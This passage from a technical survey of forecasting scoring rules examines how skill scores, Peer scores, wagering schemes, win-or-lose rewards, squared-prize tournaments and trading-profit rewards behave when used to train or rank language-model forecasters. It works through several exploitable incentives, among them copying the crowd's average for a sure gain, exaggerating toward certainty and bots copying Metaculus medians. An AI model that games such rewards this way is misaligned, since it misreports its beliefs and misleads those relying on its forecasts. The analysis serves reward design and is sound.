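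The multiplier affects training only if training omits the standard step of dividing rewards by their spread within each group. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by 25 also multiplies their spread by 25, so this step cancels the multiplier. It also cancels the divisor in the improper question-level ratio, because every answer in a group is scored against the same outcome and therefore has the same divisor. Training on the ratio then has the same effect as training on the plain Brier reward, including the overconfidence that dividing by the spread causes. If training omits this step, the ratio's bias towards the market's favoured outcome has its full effect.

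Other reward terms complicate this. Ye and colleagues add a separate reward for following the answer format and calling tools that exist. If a trainer rescaled only the forecasting score, the reward lost to a formatting mistake would be small relative to that score on questions where the market was nearly certain. Dividing by the spread would also no longer remove the multiplier exactly.

No strictly proper score, with or without a divisor, can give every uninformed forecaster a zero. A strictly proper score gives the best average result to the true probability, so if events happen 30% of the time, always forecasting 30% must score better on average than always forecasting 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove a more general version of this conflict for smooth scores. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that a score with a jump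 can be proper and still treat all constant forecasts alike. However, that score is not strictly proper, and forecasts on the same side of the base rate can score the same even when they are far apart. Used as a training reward, it could teach a model whether to forecast above or below the base rate, but not how far from it to go.

### "Brier skill score" in language-model research

Papers on language models use this name for several different formulas, so the name alone doesn't tell a reader whether a score is proper.

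In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to estimate whether the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator will materialise. They used the negative Brier loss as the training reward and the skill score only for evaluation. On 500 test questions the model's average loss was 0.1979, against 0.2238 for always stating the base rate from the training data, which gives a skill score of 11.6%. With that many questions and a baseline chosen beforehand, dividing by the baseline's loss causes negligible distortion. The distortion would have been severe if they had rewarded the model with a separate skill score for each question. With a base rate of about 33%, a model that estimated a risk's probability at 50% would have maximised its expected reward by reporting 19%.

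*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces a benchmark built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. Its score likewise divides an average loss by that of a base-rate forecast, ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate. If ȳ is the share of Yes answers among the test questions themselves, the score has the flaw that Jolliffe and Stephenson describe. The flaw hardly matters here, because the paper reports a base rate of 42%, and near that value the divisor barely changes with ȳ. Among 100 questions, one more Yes would change it from 0.244 to 0.245.

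*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves that its Brier skill score is strictly proper. The proof is sound, and it doesn't conflict with Murphy's result because the baseline is different. FutureSim replays three months of news and asks agents open-ended questions, such as who will win the Super Bowl. An agent names up to five possible answers and gives them probabilities that total at most 1. Its score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the named answers and the correct one. The baseline is to name no answers. Like a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question, it has the same loss whatever happens. That loss is exactly 1, because the correct answer gets a probability of zero, so dividing by the baseline's loss changes nothing.

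The proof takes a few lines. Write Σp² for the sum of the squared reported probabilities. If a named answer with probability p turns out to be correct, the score is 2p − Σp². If none of them is correct, the score is −Σp². Averaging over the agent's beliefs π about the named answers gives an expected score of

Σπ² − Σ(p − π)²,

which is highest when every p equals the corresponding π. The theorem takes the list of answers as given, but the formula also shows which answers to list. An honest agent expects Σπ², so it does best to name the five it considers most likely. The result does assume that the named answers are distinct and that the language model that checks them matches each one correctly.

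An honest agent never expects a negative score, however little it knows, but several models scored below zero, including the open-weight models in their recommended set-ups. Ignorance alone can't explain this, because a well-calibrated agent that knew almost nothing would score slightly above zero. Those models put too much probability on wrong answers. Even GPT-5.5, which had the best score, gave at least 50% to its top answer in 27% of the cases where that answer was wrong. A positive score here shows only that an agent did better than saying nothing, which is much easier than beating a market price.

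## Comparison with the average of other forecasters

A platform can also compare a forecaster with the other people answering the same question. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else. Suppose three people put an event at 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.693, −0.357 and −0.105, which average −0.385. A fourth forecaster who said 80% has a log score of −0.223 and therefore a Peer score of +16.2.

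The Peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero, because participants gain points only at each other's expense. The typical score is still slightly positive. Up to November 2023, the median on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions was +2, with a smaller number of large losses offsetting many small gains.

The Peer score is another score difference, so a forecaster still does best in expectation by reporting their true beliefs, as long as the others don't react to that report. However, the reward for copying changes.

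### The sure gain from averaging

Repeating a market price earns exactly zero when the baseline is the score of that price. Repeating the average of other people's forecasts usually earns more than zero when the baseline is the average of their scores. With peers at 50%, 70% and 90%, the fourth forecaster faces these Peer scores:

| Report | If the answer is Yes | If the answer is No |
|---|---|---|
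| 60% | −12.6 | +48.4 |
| 70% | +2.8 | +19.6 |
| 73.4% | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| 80% | +16.2 | −21.0 |
| 90% | +28.0 | −90.3 |

The average of the three forecasts is 70%. Reporting that average, or any other probability between 68.0% and 75.3%, gains points whether or not the event happens and requires no knowledge of the event.

This is because the logarithm is concave (its curve bends downward), so the log of an average is never lower than the average of the logs. If the event happens, the average forecast therefore scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The same is true if it doesn't happen, when the score depends on the probabilities they gave to No, which average 30%. The two scores are equal only when all the forecasters agree.

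To earn the peers' average score whichever outcome occurs, a forecast would have to give 68.0% to Yes and 24.7% to No, the geometric means of the peers' probabilities. These add up to only 92.7%, so the Peer score in effect compares everyone with an opponent who leaves 7.3 points of probability unassigned. Anyone who adds some of those points to each of the opponent's two probabilities beats that opponent whichever outcome occurs.

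With the Brier loss the free gain has an exact size. If the peers' forecasts have mean m and variance V, an honest forecaster with belief q expects to beat their average loss by

(q − m)² + V.

Only the first term rewards knowing something that the average forecast leaves out. The second term, V, is the same for either outcome, and a forecaster who copies the average receives all of it. In this example V is 0.027. A forecaster who correctly believes 80% expects a reward of 0.037, and could get nearly three quarters of that by repeating the average. *Evolving with Open Worlds* builds its baseline from the average Brier score of several AI systems, so its reward includes the same kind of term.

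A forecaster who disagrees with the average still expects a higher score from reporting their own belief than from copying the average. Someone who believes the event is 90% likely expects a Peer score of 16.1 for reporting 90% and 4.5 for reporting the average of 70%. But a positive Peer score is weak evidence of an edge over the crowd, because a forecaster with no edge can get one by reporting the average. If a skipped question counts as zero and the total decides the ranking, such a forecaster should report the average on every question. The gains from doing so are largest on the questions where the others disagree most.

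Group-relative training computes a kind of Peer score among one model's own answers. With eight answers to a question, an answer's reward minus the group average is seven eighths of its lead over the average of the other seven. The sure gain appears here too. When a model trained on the Brier reward answers 60%, 70% and 80%, the 70% answer scores 0.007 above the group's average whether or not the event happens. This gain carries no information about the event, but it makes the model's answers less scattered, which improves accuracy. Subtracting the average score of outside forecasters would have no effect here, because that score is the same for every answer and cancels, just as a market's score does.

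### Paying forecasters from a common pot

The same sure gain exists in betting schemes, where it is worth money. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed competitive scoring rules in 2004, which reward each member of a group for scoring better than the others. The members' gains and losses cancel, so nobody outside the group has to pay for the forecasts. Their scheme required everyone to stake the same amount. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, allow different stakes. A bettor who stakes m dollars makes a profit of

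m × (own score − average score),

where scores lie between 0 and 1 and the average gives each bettor weight in proportion to their stake. Nobody can lose more than they staked.

This average includes the bettor's own score, unlike the average used in the Peer score. Honest forecasts still give the best expected profit, because they give the best expected score and a better expected score always means a better expected profit. For example, if someone who put up a quarter of the pot raises their own score by 0.10, the average rises by 0.025, which leaves 0.075 of extra profit per dollar.

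Including the bettor's own stake also stops people from gaining by opening several accounts. The Peer score lacks this protection. If a forecaster with three rivals and a Peer score of +8 entered the same forecast from a second account, each account would get +6, for a total of +12. A platform that uses the Peer score therefore has to check identities, and the general competition rules of Metaculus (2025) allow one entry per person. Lambert and colleagues prove that only their family of schemes combines this protection with honesty, anonymity, a balanced budget and a condition they call normality. Normality means that one bettor's expected gain never comes with an expected gain for another.

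Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) that these schemes allow a riskless profit whenever bettors disagree. With the same forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90%, and $10 staked on each, a fourth bettor who stakes $10 on the average, 70%, makes 20 cents under the Brier score whether or not the event happens. The fourth bettor needs only a rough guess at the others' forecasts, since any forecast from about 66% to 72% guarantees a profit. Chen and colleagues point out that the rewards may therefore not go to the best-informed participants.

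The copier can make this profit because both papers assume that bettors have immutable beliefs, meaning that they keep their own estimates even after seeing everyone else's. Each bettor therefore expects to profit, even though the profits sum to zero. If all bettors took each other's forecasts seriously, they would move towards them, and the disagreement that the copier profits from would vanish.

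*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) removes the sure profit with a new family of schemes, which compare each forecaster's score with the score of an aggregate of the others' reports instead of with the average of the others' scores. In a simple version with the Brier score and the arithmetic mean, the forecaster at 50% now has a baseline of 80%, the one at 70% has 70%, and the one at 90% has 60%. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.21, 0 and +0.15. If it doesn't, they are +0.39, 0 and −0.45. Both sets add up to −0.06, so the organiser keeps 0.06. Honest reporting is still optimal because nobody's report enters their own baseline, and copying that baseline now earns nothing. A trainer has no budget to balance, so the negative total is not a drawback in training.

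Forecasters can also gain by colluding. Chun and Shachter, whose 2011 result Chen and colleagues discuss, found that members of a group can raise their total payoff by all making the same prediction. If the forecasters at 50% and 90% both switch to 70%, their combined Brier loss falls by 0.08 whatever the outcome, which raises their total payoff at the expense of the other forecasters. Lambert and colleagues had written that their scheme makes groups as well as individuals honest, but this is true of a group only if its members share the same belief.

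*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) finds further weaknesses in such schemes when they are used with language models. A rational bettor stakes nothing when it expects to score below the pool's average and as much as possible otherwise, so the size of its stake carries little information about how large an advantage it expects. The guarantee of honesty also depends on fixed beliefs, and may fail once agents revise their forecasts after seeing one another's. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, a later paper by Lambert and colleagues, finds that the Brier version still performs well when people learn from others' actions. The two findings are compatible, since a scheme can work well without making honesty the best policy in every case. But when language models read each other's forecasts, it is safer to plan for the guarantee of honesty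 to fail.

### From the median's score to the average score

Metaculus used to compare forecasters with an aggregate through its Relative score, which is the log score of the forecast minus the log score of the median forecast. A forecaster who copies the median therefore scores zero. One who says 80% when the median is 40% scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if the event happens.

Metaculus gives two main reasons for replacing the Relative score with the Peer score. First, the Community Prediction, Metaculus's published median, is very hard to beat, so most users had negative Relative scores. Many found this demoralising and participated less in tournaments. Second, any improvement to the way Metaculus combined forecasts would have lowered everyone's Relative score. The average Peer score is zero by construction, and improving the aggregate doesn't lower anyone's Peer score.

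These are good reasons for a site that depends on volunteers, but they don't apply to training a model. A negative reward doesn't discourage a model, and the whole purpose of training may be to find out what the model adds to the crowd. The older score's zero was more useful for that purpose.

Copying the arithmetic mean of the other forecasts guarantees a gain, but copying a median, such as the Community Prediction, can produce a loss. If the others forecast 60%, 60% and 95%, the median is 60%, and copying it scores −15.3 if the event happens and +69.3 if it doesn't. Copying the mean, 71.7%, scores +2.5 if the event happens and +34.8 if it doesn't.

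The Community Prediction's positive Peer score is therefore an empirical fact about Metaculus. Metaculus argues that the median beats most forecasters, because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often than most of their forecasts, and so must beat their average score. That last step isn't strictly valid. In the example above, the median matches two of the three forecasters and still scores below their average when the event happens. But the conclusion usually holds in practice, because a log score can fall much further below the typical score than it can rise above it, so a few bad forecasts pull the average down.

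Frequent updating matters because Metaculus keeps scoring a forecast until the forecaster changes it. A bot that copied the median every hour would gain points relative to everyone who forecast once and never updated.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Copying was already a problem under the Relative score. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot repeating the median would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and taken about 15% of the prize pool. The bot would have scored zero on every question, but most of its rivals scored below zero, and the prize formula still paid something for a score of zero.

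The remedy was to hide the median from forecasters for a period at the start of each question. A more sophisticated bot could forecast 50% during that period and copy the median afterwards. From data on two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of a question's life would have put such a bot in the bottom half of the rankings. Hiding it throughout would reward independent skill even better, but Metaculus also exists to give the public a current forecast. In a later account of the scoring changes, Metaculus wrote that the hidden period usually lasts two or three days, although it lasts weeks for some tournament questions.

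After a short hidden period, forecasters still have plenty of time to copy the average. A reader objected that anyone could collect endless points this way on Metaculus. Metaculus replied that copying the Community Prediction at all times would give a high total of Baseline scores, and that hidden periods only partly offset this. It was considering an accuracy measure that ignores forecasts at or near the Community Prediction. That would stop copiers, but it would also give someone who honestly agrees with the crowd a reason to move their forecast just far enough away to count.

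Spot scores deal with copying more directly. A spot score uses the same formula but counts only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. With that timing, a spot Peer score compares forecasts that people had to make before seeing the median. Scoring at a single moment doesn't prevent copying if the crowd's forecast was already visible.

### What tournament bots can see

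Metaculus has run tournaments for AI forecasting bots since 2024. In the first one, Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours, hid the Community Prediction while it was open, and scored the forecast each bot had in place when it closed. The rules still let bots use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on other platforms or elsewhere on Metaculus. Some questions were modified versions of existing ones, so a bot could find a crowd forecast for a very similar question. When a tournament question was repeated, earlier forecasts on it were public. Partly for this reason, Metaculus proposed giving a question half its original weight the second time it appeared and a third of that original weight the third time.

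The current tournaments work similarly. Metaculus (2026) takes some questions for its summer tournament from its main site and writes others specially, and it doesn't require bots to update their forecasts. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their spot Peer scores and hid the forecasts of its Pros, a team of ten selected human forecasters, so that bots couldn't copy them. With spot scoring at the default time, a bot's score is fixed before the Community Prediction for that question appears. The basic rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* for spring 2026 exclude human involvement in the forecasts and require each bot to explain its reasoning, but don't mention outside forecasts such as market prices. If the permission from 2024 still holds, a bot can do well by finding a relevant Polymarket price that weaker bots overlook.

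The spring results also show how much a Peer score depends on which other forecasters are included. GreeneiBot2 placed first among 173 bots with an average of +18.9. Metaculus ranked humans and bots together on the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, and the ten bots in the top 20 had average scores between +13 and +23.

The top bot alone averaged −4.5 against the Pros' combined forecast on the head-to-head score, which is a Peer score with only one opponent. With one opponent, a forecaster cannot get a sure gain by averaging opponents' differing forecasts, so the score is an ordinary difference in log scores. Combining between two and ten of the best bots gave scores of around −2. The ten-bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to +2.37, even though nine of the ten Pros had individually finished above every bot. The strongest bots were far ahead of the average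 competitor but, on the point estimates, slightly behind the Pros' combined forecast.

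## Rewards for winning, rank and prizes

Some rewards depend only on whether a forecaster beat the baseline, not on the margin. A benchmark may report the share of questions on which a model had a lower loss than the market, and a contest may pay only the top scorer. Under such rewards, a forecaster can do better by misreporting its beliefs, even when the underlying score is strictly proper.

### Beating the baseline by any margin

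Suppose a market gives an event a 90% chance and a forecaster believes it is 80% likely. The reward is 1 if the forecaster's Brier loss is lower than the market's and 0 otherwise. Any report above 90% earns the reward if the event happens, and any report below 90% earns it if the event doesn't happen.

| Report | Chance of beating the market | Expected edge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.0100 |
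| 89% | 20% | +0.0019 |
| 91% | 80% | −0.0021 |
| 99% | 80% | −0.0261 |

The honest report has the best expected edge but wins only 20% of the time. Reporting 91% wins 80% of the time but is less accurate than the market on average. Every report above 90% wins equally often, but 91% loses the least accuracy, so a forecaster who cares even slightly about accuracy should report just above the market. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the same numbers in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* for a contest between two people who believe 80% and 90%.

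A forecaster has the best chance of beating the market by reporting a probability above the market's if they think the event is more likely than not, and below it if they think the event is less likely than not. An honest report already does this unless the market favors the same outcome at least as strongly. The reward therefore discourages forecasters from correcting a market they think is overconfident, but not one they think is underconfident.

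It also makes win rates nearly useless as evidence of skill. If a market's prices are accurate and all are 90%, a forecaster who always says 91% beats the market on nine questions out of ten without knowing anything beyond the market price.

Subtracting the market's score has no effect in group-relative training, but a win-or-lose reward depends on whether an answer is above or below the market's forecast. If the market is at 60%, answers of 65%, 70% and 80% all win if the event happens and all lose if it doesn't, so the reward doesn't train the model to prefer one of them over the others.

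Rewarding only the best answer in each group is no better. If the answers are 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one never wins, even when the evidence supports exactly 70%.

### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used a win-or-lose test to train an early forecasting system built on GPT-4. For each training question and forecast date, they ran two news searches and gave the results to two models under four prompts each. This produced 16 answers, each with written reasoning and a probability. They kept only the answers with a lower Brier loss than the crowd's forecast, then fine-tuned a model to imitate them. Imitating only these answers pushes a model in the same direction as a reward of 1 for beating the crowd and 0 otherwise.

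Selecting on the outcome in this way causes overconfidence. Suppose the crowd correctly says 90%, and a model with no further information answers 85% half the time and 95% the other half. When the event happens, only the 95% answers pass the filter, and when it doesn't, only the 85% answers do. Since the event happens 90% of the time, the answers that pass average 94%, up from 90% before filtering. If the model had answered 80% or 100% instead, they would average 98%. The filter exaggerates the probability of the likelier outcome more when the model's answers are more spread out.

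Halawi and colleagues anticipated this and made two corrections. They discarded any answer more than 15 points from the crowd's forecast, and they averaged each remaining probability with the crowd's to make the training target, so no target can be more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 60%, the event happens, and the candidate answers are 55%, 70% and 80%. The 55% answer is discarded because it is less accurate than the crowd's, and the 80% answer because it is too far from it. The 70% answer is kept, and the training target is 65%.

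In the earlier example with answers of 85% and 95%, averaging lowers the mean target from 94% to 92%, which halves the bias. Because of the distance limit, a model that correctly finds strong evidence for 85% when the crowd says 60% never learns from that answer, whatever the outcome.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, see the filter as a compromise between training on outcomes and training on market prices. Outcomes alone can push a model's forecasts towards 0% and 100%, while market prices alone make it hard for a model to surpass the market. They also suggest rewarding accuracy and penalising distance from the market price. This would limit extreme forecasts, but the combined reward isn't a proper scoring rule. With a Brier reward and an equally weighted penalty on the squared distance from the market, a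 forecaster who believes 80% when the market says 60% does best to report 70%.

Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 answers, of which 13,253 passed all the tests. To save money, they trained on only the 6,000 most recent. The finished system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from a version of GPT-4 without this training. Its average Brier loss on new questions was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. Removing the fine-tuned model raised the loss to 0.186, and also removing the news search raised it to 0.206, so finding articles helped more than the training did.

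The system was slightly underconfident, which Halawi and colleagues suspect came from the models' safety training. The underconfidence doesn't show that the two corrections worked, because combining six forecasts also pulls the result towards the middle, and no experiment removed the corrections to test their effect.

### Prizes that grow with the square of the score

Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores. Since March 2024, it has divided the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, and forecasters with a negative total get nothing. In an example from Sylvain's announcement for Metaculus, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool.

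Metaculus wanted to reward its best forecasters without giving one person nearly all the money. Sylvain's companion post, *New Tournament Scoring*, reports that prizes proportional to total Peer score would have spread the money too evenly in past tournaments. With squared totals, the winner would have received 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the previous rule. Another advantage of squared Peer scores is that adding a question everyone finds easy doesn't change the prizes.

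Stating honest beliefs maximises a forecaster's expected total, which is why the announcement advises it. But the prize depends on the square of the total, so a gamble that lowers the expected total can raise the expected prize.

The problem is worst with a single question. Suppose the other forecasters all say 50%, one forecaster believes 60%, and the prize pool is large enough that one person's score hardly changes the value of a point. If the event happens, an honest report of 60% scores +18 and a report of 99% scores +68. If it doesn't happen, both score below zero and earn nothing. The 99% report therefore wins money as often as the honest one, but its prize is about 14 times as large.

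Metaculus replies that the rule is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Extending the example to more questions, with the same belief of 60% and the same rival forecasts of 50% on each, supports this only for fairly large tournaments:

| Independent questions | Most profitable report | Expected prize compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% (the site's limit) | 14 times |
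| 30 | about 72% | 1.8 times |
| 100 | about 65% | 1.2 times |
| 300 | about 62% | 1.04 times |

As questions accumulate, luck averages out and a forecaster's expected total matters more than its spread, so forecasters with a higher expected total have less reason to exaggerate. Someone who averages +20 per question over 300 questions would gain the most by shifting a 60% forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who expects to finish near zero has more reason to gamble, because a bad loss pays the same as a narrow one. The $50 minimum prize that Metaculus introduced in 2025 creates a similar incentive for anyone on course to win slightly less than that.

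Correlated questions weaken Metaculus's defence. If all 300 questions depend on one election and resolve together, each forecaster's total is 300 times their score on one question, and exaggerating to 99% again multiplies the prize by 14. If the questions form 30 independent groups of ten, and those within each group resolve together, the best report is about 72%, as with 30 separate questions. Metaculus asks 300–500 questions in each season of its main tournament for AI bots, but these may depend on far fewer independent events.

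Even a few linked questions can make exaggeration profitable. In a contest with 100 independent questions and 50 that all depend on one election, a forecaster who is honest on the first 100 but reports 99% on the other 50 expects about ten times the prize of someone who is honest throughout. Metaculus guards against this by giving strongly correlated questions less weight. If each of the 50 election questions counted for a fiftieth of a normal question, exaggerating on them would lower the expected prize. This works only if the organisers notice the connection in advance, which is easy for an election but hard for an unexpected war or a market crash.

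### Winner-takes-all contests

A contest that pays only the top few places gives contestants a reason to study each other as well as the events they are forecasting. Witkowski and colleagues cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, held on the data-science platform Kaggle. He modelled each team's chances and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

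In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a forecaster who knew the correct probability distribution for every question but competed against 30 others on only five questions. With honest forecasts, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%. After about ten questions, the incentive to distort any single forecast was much smaller.

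Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that even a long contest doesn't always make everyone roughly honest, though many organisers have inferred that it does. Weak forecasters exaggerate because they need luck to win, while a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving their forecasts towards their rivals' forecasts.

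For example, suppose the leader knows that one outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while everyone else forecasts 50%. Under the Brier score, a leader who honestly forecasts 90% wins if the more likely outcome happens in more than 70% of the events. A leader who forecasts 70% needs it to happen in only more than 60%. Forecasting 70% gives a worse expected score but makes the leader even less likely to lose.

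The theorem holds for any large number of events, but the gain may be negligible. With 32 events, the honest leader in this example loses about 0.08% of the time, and the cautious one less than 0.001%. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants are approximately honest if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's forecasts. The worst distortions are therefore most likely in short contests and those where a few shared events decide many questions.

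Ranking people against each other also discourages them from sharing evidence, since helping a rival hurts their own rank. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of their questions. They suspect the incentives are partly responsible, though writing comments also takes time.

### Picking the top model from a leaderboard

A developer who deploys whichever model tops a leaderboard is running a winner-takes-all contest, even if no model adjusts its forecasts to win. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin determines whether all the flips have a two-thirds chance of landing heads or of landing tails. One model always gives heads a 67% chance, another always gives it 33%, and a third gives the honest forecast of 50%.

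If the flips favour heads, the first model averages a log score of −0.64 per flip, the honest model −0.69 and the second model −0.87. If they favour tails, the first and second models swap scores. Over enough flips, one of the two overconfident models almost always comes first, ahead of the honest one. But if the hidden coin is tossed again for the next series, the previous winner's expected average score is −0.75, worse than the honest model's.

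The result of a presidential election can affect the answers to many forecasting questions. Models that assume different winners will make consistent bets on taxes, trade and appointments, and the leaderboard will favour those that guessed right. Paleka and colleagues don't claim that current models do this deliberately, and note that the models' forecasts are often too inconsistent for it. They recommend testing models over several separate periods, with new forecast dates for each, so that one election can't decide every result.

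Selection can inflate results even without a shared event. Halawi and colleagues used validation questions, set aside for tuning their system, to look for conditions in which it did well. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system had a Brier loss of 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246. On the final test questions that met the same condition, the lead almost vanished, at 0.238 against 0.240. They had chosen the condition because the original lead was large, so some of that lead was probably luck.

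In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the role of luck by scoring each forecaster against a less noisy target than the outcome. Their method uses the other questions to learn how best to combine everyone else's forecasts, then measures how far the forecaster's own forecast is from that combination. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, the resulting scores predicted people's performance on further questions better than ordinary scores did.

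However, it would be a poor reward for finding what the crowd has missed. If the others' best combined forecast is 60% and a model has found conclusive evidence that the event will happen, reporting 99% puts it 39 points from the target. A model that guessed the combined forecast would get a perfect score. Srinivasan and colleagues say that the incentives are hard to analyse, and they offer no proof that forecasters do best by reporting honestly.

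### Contests that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. For any given outcomes and rival forecasts, a forecaster either wins or doesn't, so many different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts buy a better chance of winning. With n contestants and a score between 0 and 1, each contestant's chance is

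1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances add up to 1, and each contestant's chance rises linearly with their own score. Honest forecasting is therefore still optimal under a strictly proper score, as it is when the reward is a score difference. Dividing each contestant's score by the total would also give chances that add up to 1, but the total would depend on the outcome, which is the flaw in the ratio skill score.

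In the contest between forecasters who believe 80% and 90%, the first now expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and 49.9% by reporting 91%. The lottery makes honest reporting the better choice, but it barely distinguishes between good and bad forecasters. With n contestants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 has at most a 2% chance, however many questions there are.

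The second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. Honesty is guaranteed only if contestants treat the questions as unrelated, so the guarantee can fail when an election affects many of them. Neither design can use the log score, because it has no lower limit.

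The second design also needs many more questions than an ordinary contest. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the number needed for n contestants grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. Going from 10 contestants to 100 therefore multiplies the number of questions by 20 in the second design and by two in an ordinary contest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used such a lottery, and think organisers dislike the randomness.

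A contest organiser needs a lottery because there is only one prize. A trainer can reward every answer separately, so it can use each answer's chance of winning as the reward without drawing a winner. This reward is the score difference, rescaled, so it still reflects how much better one forecast was than another.

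## Trading profit as a reward

A market price is an offer to trade as well as a forecast, so a trainer could let a model bet against the price and use its profit as the reward. A Yes share bought at price b pays $1 if the event happens (y = 1) and nothing if it doesn't (y = 0), so its profit is y − b. A forecaster that believes the probability is q expects to make q − b on each Yes share and b − q on each No share, so it expects a profit only if it thinks the price is wrong. The trainer also needs a rule for converting the model's forecast into a number of shares, and whether reporting its true belief maximises the model's expected reward depends on that rule.

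### The same stake on every question

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) use the simplest rule for their benchmark, Prophet Arena. They bet $1 on Yes if the model's probability is above the market's and $1 on No if it is below, then report the average payout, where $1 means breaking even.

Under this rule, an honest report always backs the side the forecaster expects to profit from, which isn't true of a reward for beating the market's score. Suppose a Yes share costs 90 cents and the forecaster believes the probability is 80%. A No share costs 10 cents, so $1 buys ten of them, and a 20% chance of $10 gives an expected payout of $2. Spending $1 on Yes shares gives an expected payout of only 89 cents. However, every report below 90% places the same bet, so the reward is proper but not strictly proper. A model could learn from it which side of the market price to be on,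 but not how far from the price its report should be.

A worse forecast can therefore earn more. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the market probability is 50% and the true probability is 60%. A forecast of 45% has an expected Brier loss of 0.26 and leads to a bet on No, which loses 10 cents per share on average. A forecast of 90% has a higher expected Brier loss, 0.33, but leads to a bet on Yes, which gains 10 cents per share on average.

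None of the 23 model configurations tested broke even on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi that had resolved by October 2025. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the lowest Brier loss, 0.184 against the market's 0.187, and returned 94 cents per dollar bet. GPT-4o had a higher loss, 0.198, but returned 97 cents, with a margin of error of about 10 cents. The market's own forecast returned only 90 cents under the same betting rule. Breaking even is therefore a harsh test of forecasting skill, because a forecaster that adds nothing to the market price loses about 10 cents per dollar.

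### Larger stakes for larger disagreements

A trainer who wants the size of the disagreement to matter could have the model buy 2(p − b) Yes shares, with a negative number meaning No shares. If the model can buy them all at the current price, its profit is

2(p − b)(y − b) = [(b − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − b)².

The part in square brackets is the Brier score difference. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the market, and the forecaster collects it whatever happens. With the market at 50% and a belief of 60%, the expected values are:

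| Report | Score difference | Bonus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | +0.01 | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| 80% | −0.03 | 0.09 | +0.06 |
| 100% | −0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

Reporting certainty earns five times as much as reporting honestly, although it is much less accurate than the market. Expected profit is 2(p − b)(q − b), where p is the forecaster's actual belief, q is the reported probability and b is the market's probability. Profit rises in a straight line as the report moves further from the market's probability in the right direction, so the most profitable report is always 0% or 100%.

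Group-relative training doesn't remove the bonus, because the bonus differs between answers to the same question. If the market price is 60%, the evidence supports 70% and the model answers 60%, 70% and 80%, the expected profits are 0, 0.02 and 0.04. Training would favour the 80% answer and keep pushing forecasts upwards. A model with no information beyond the price has an expected profit of zero whatever it reports, so this reward doesn't penalise it for straying from the price, whereas a score difference would.

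The bonus makes an edge easier to detect. When the market says 60% and a forecaster rightly says 65%, the expected profit is 0.005, twice the expected score difference, and both have a standard deviation of 0.048. The expected profit reaches two standard errors after about 365 independent questions, compared with 1,460 for the score difference. But a forecaster who said 90% on all those questions would pass the test just as easily, because it detects only whether the forecaster is on the right side of the price.

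### Kelly stakes and the log score

Under the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, a bettor chooses the stake that makes their bankroll grow fastest in the long run. On a yes-or-no market, a bettor who gives Yes a probability p puts a fraction p of the bankroll on Yes and 1 − p on No. The two bets partly cancel, so when p is above the market price b, the bettor can instead stake (p − b)/(1 − b) of the bankroll on Yes.

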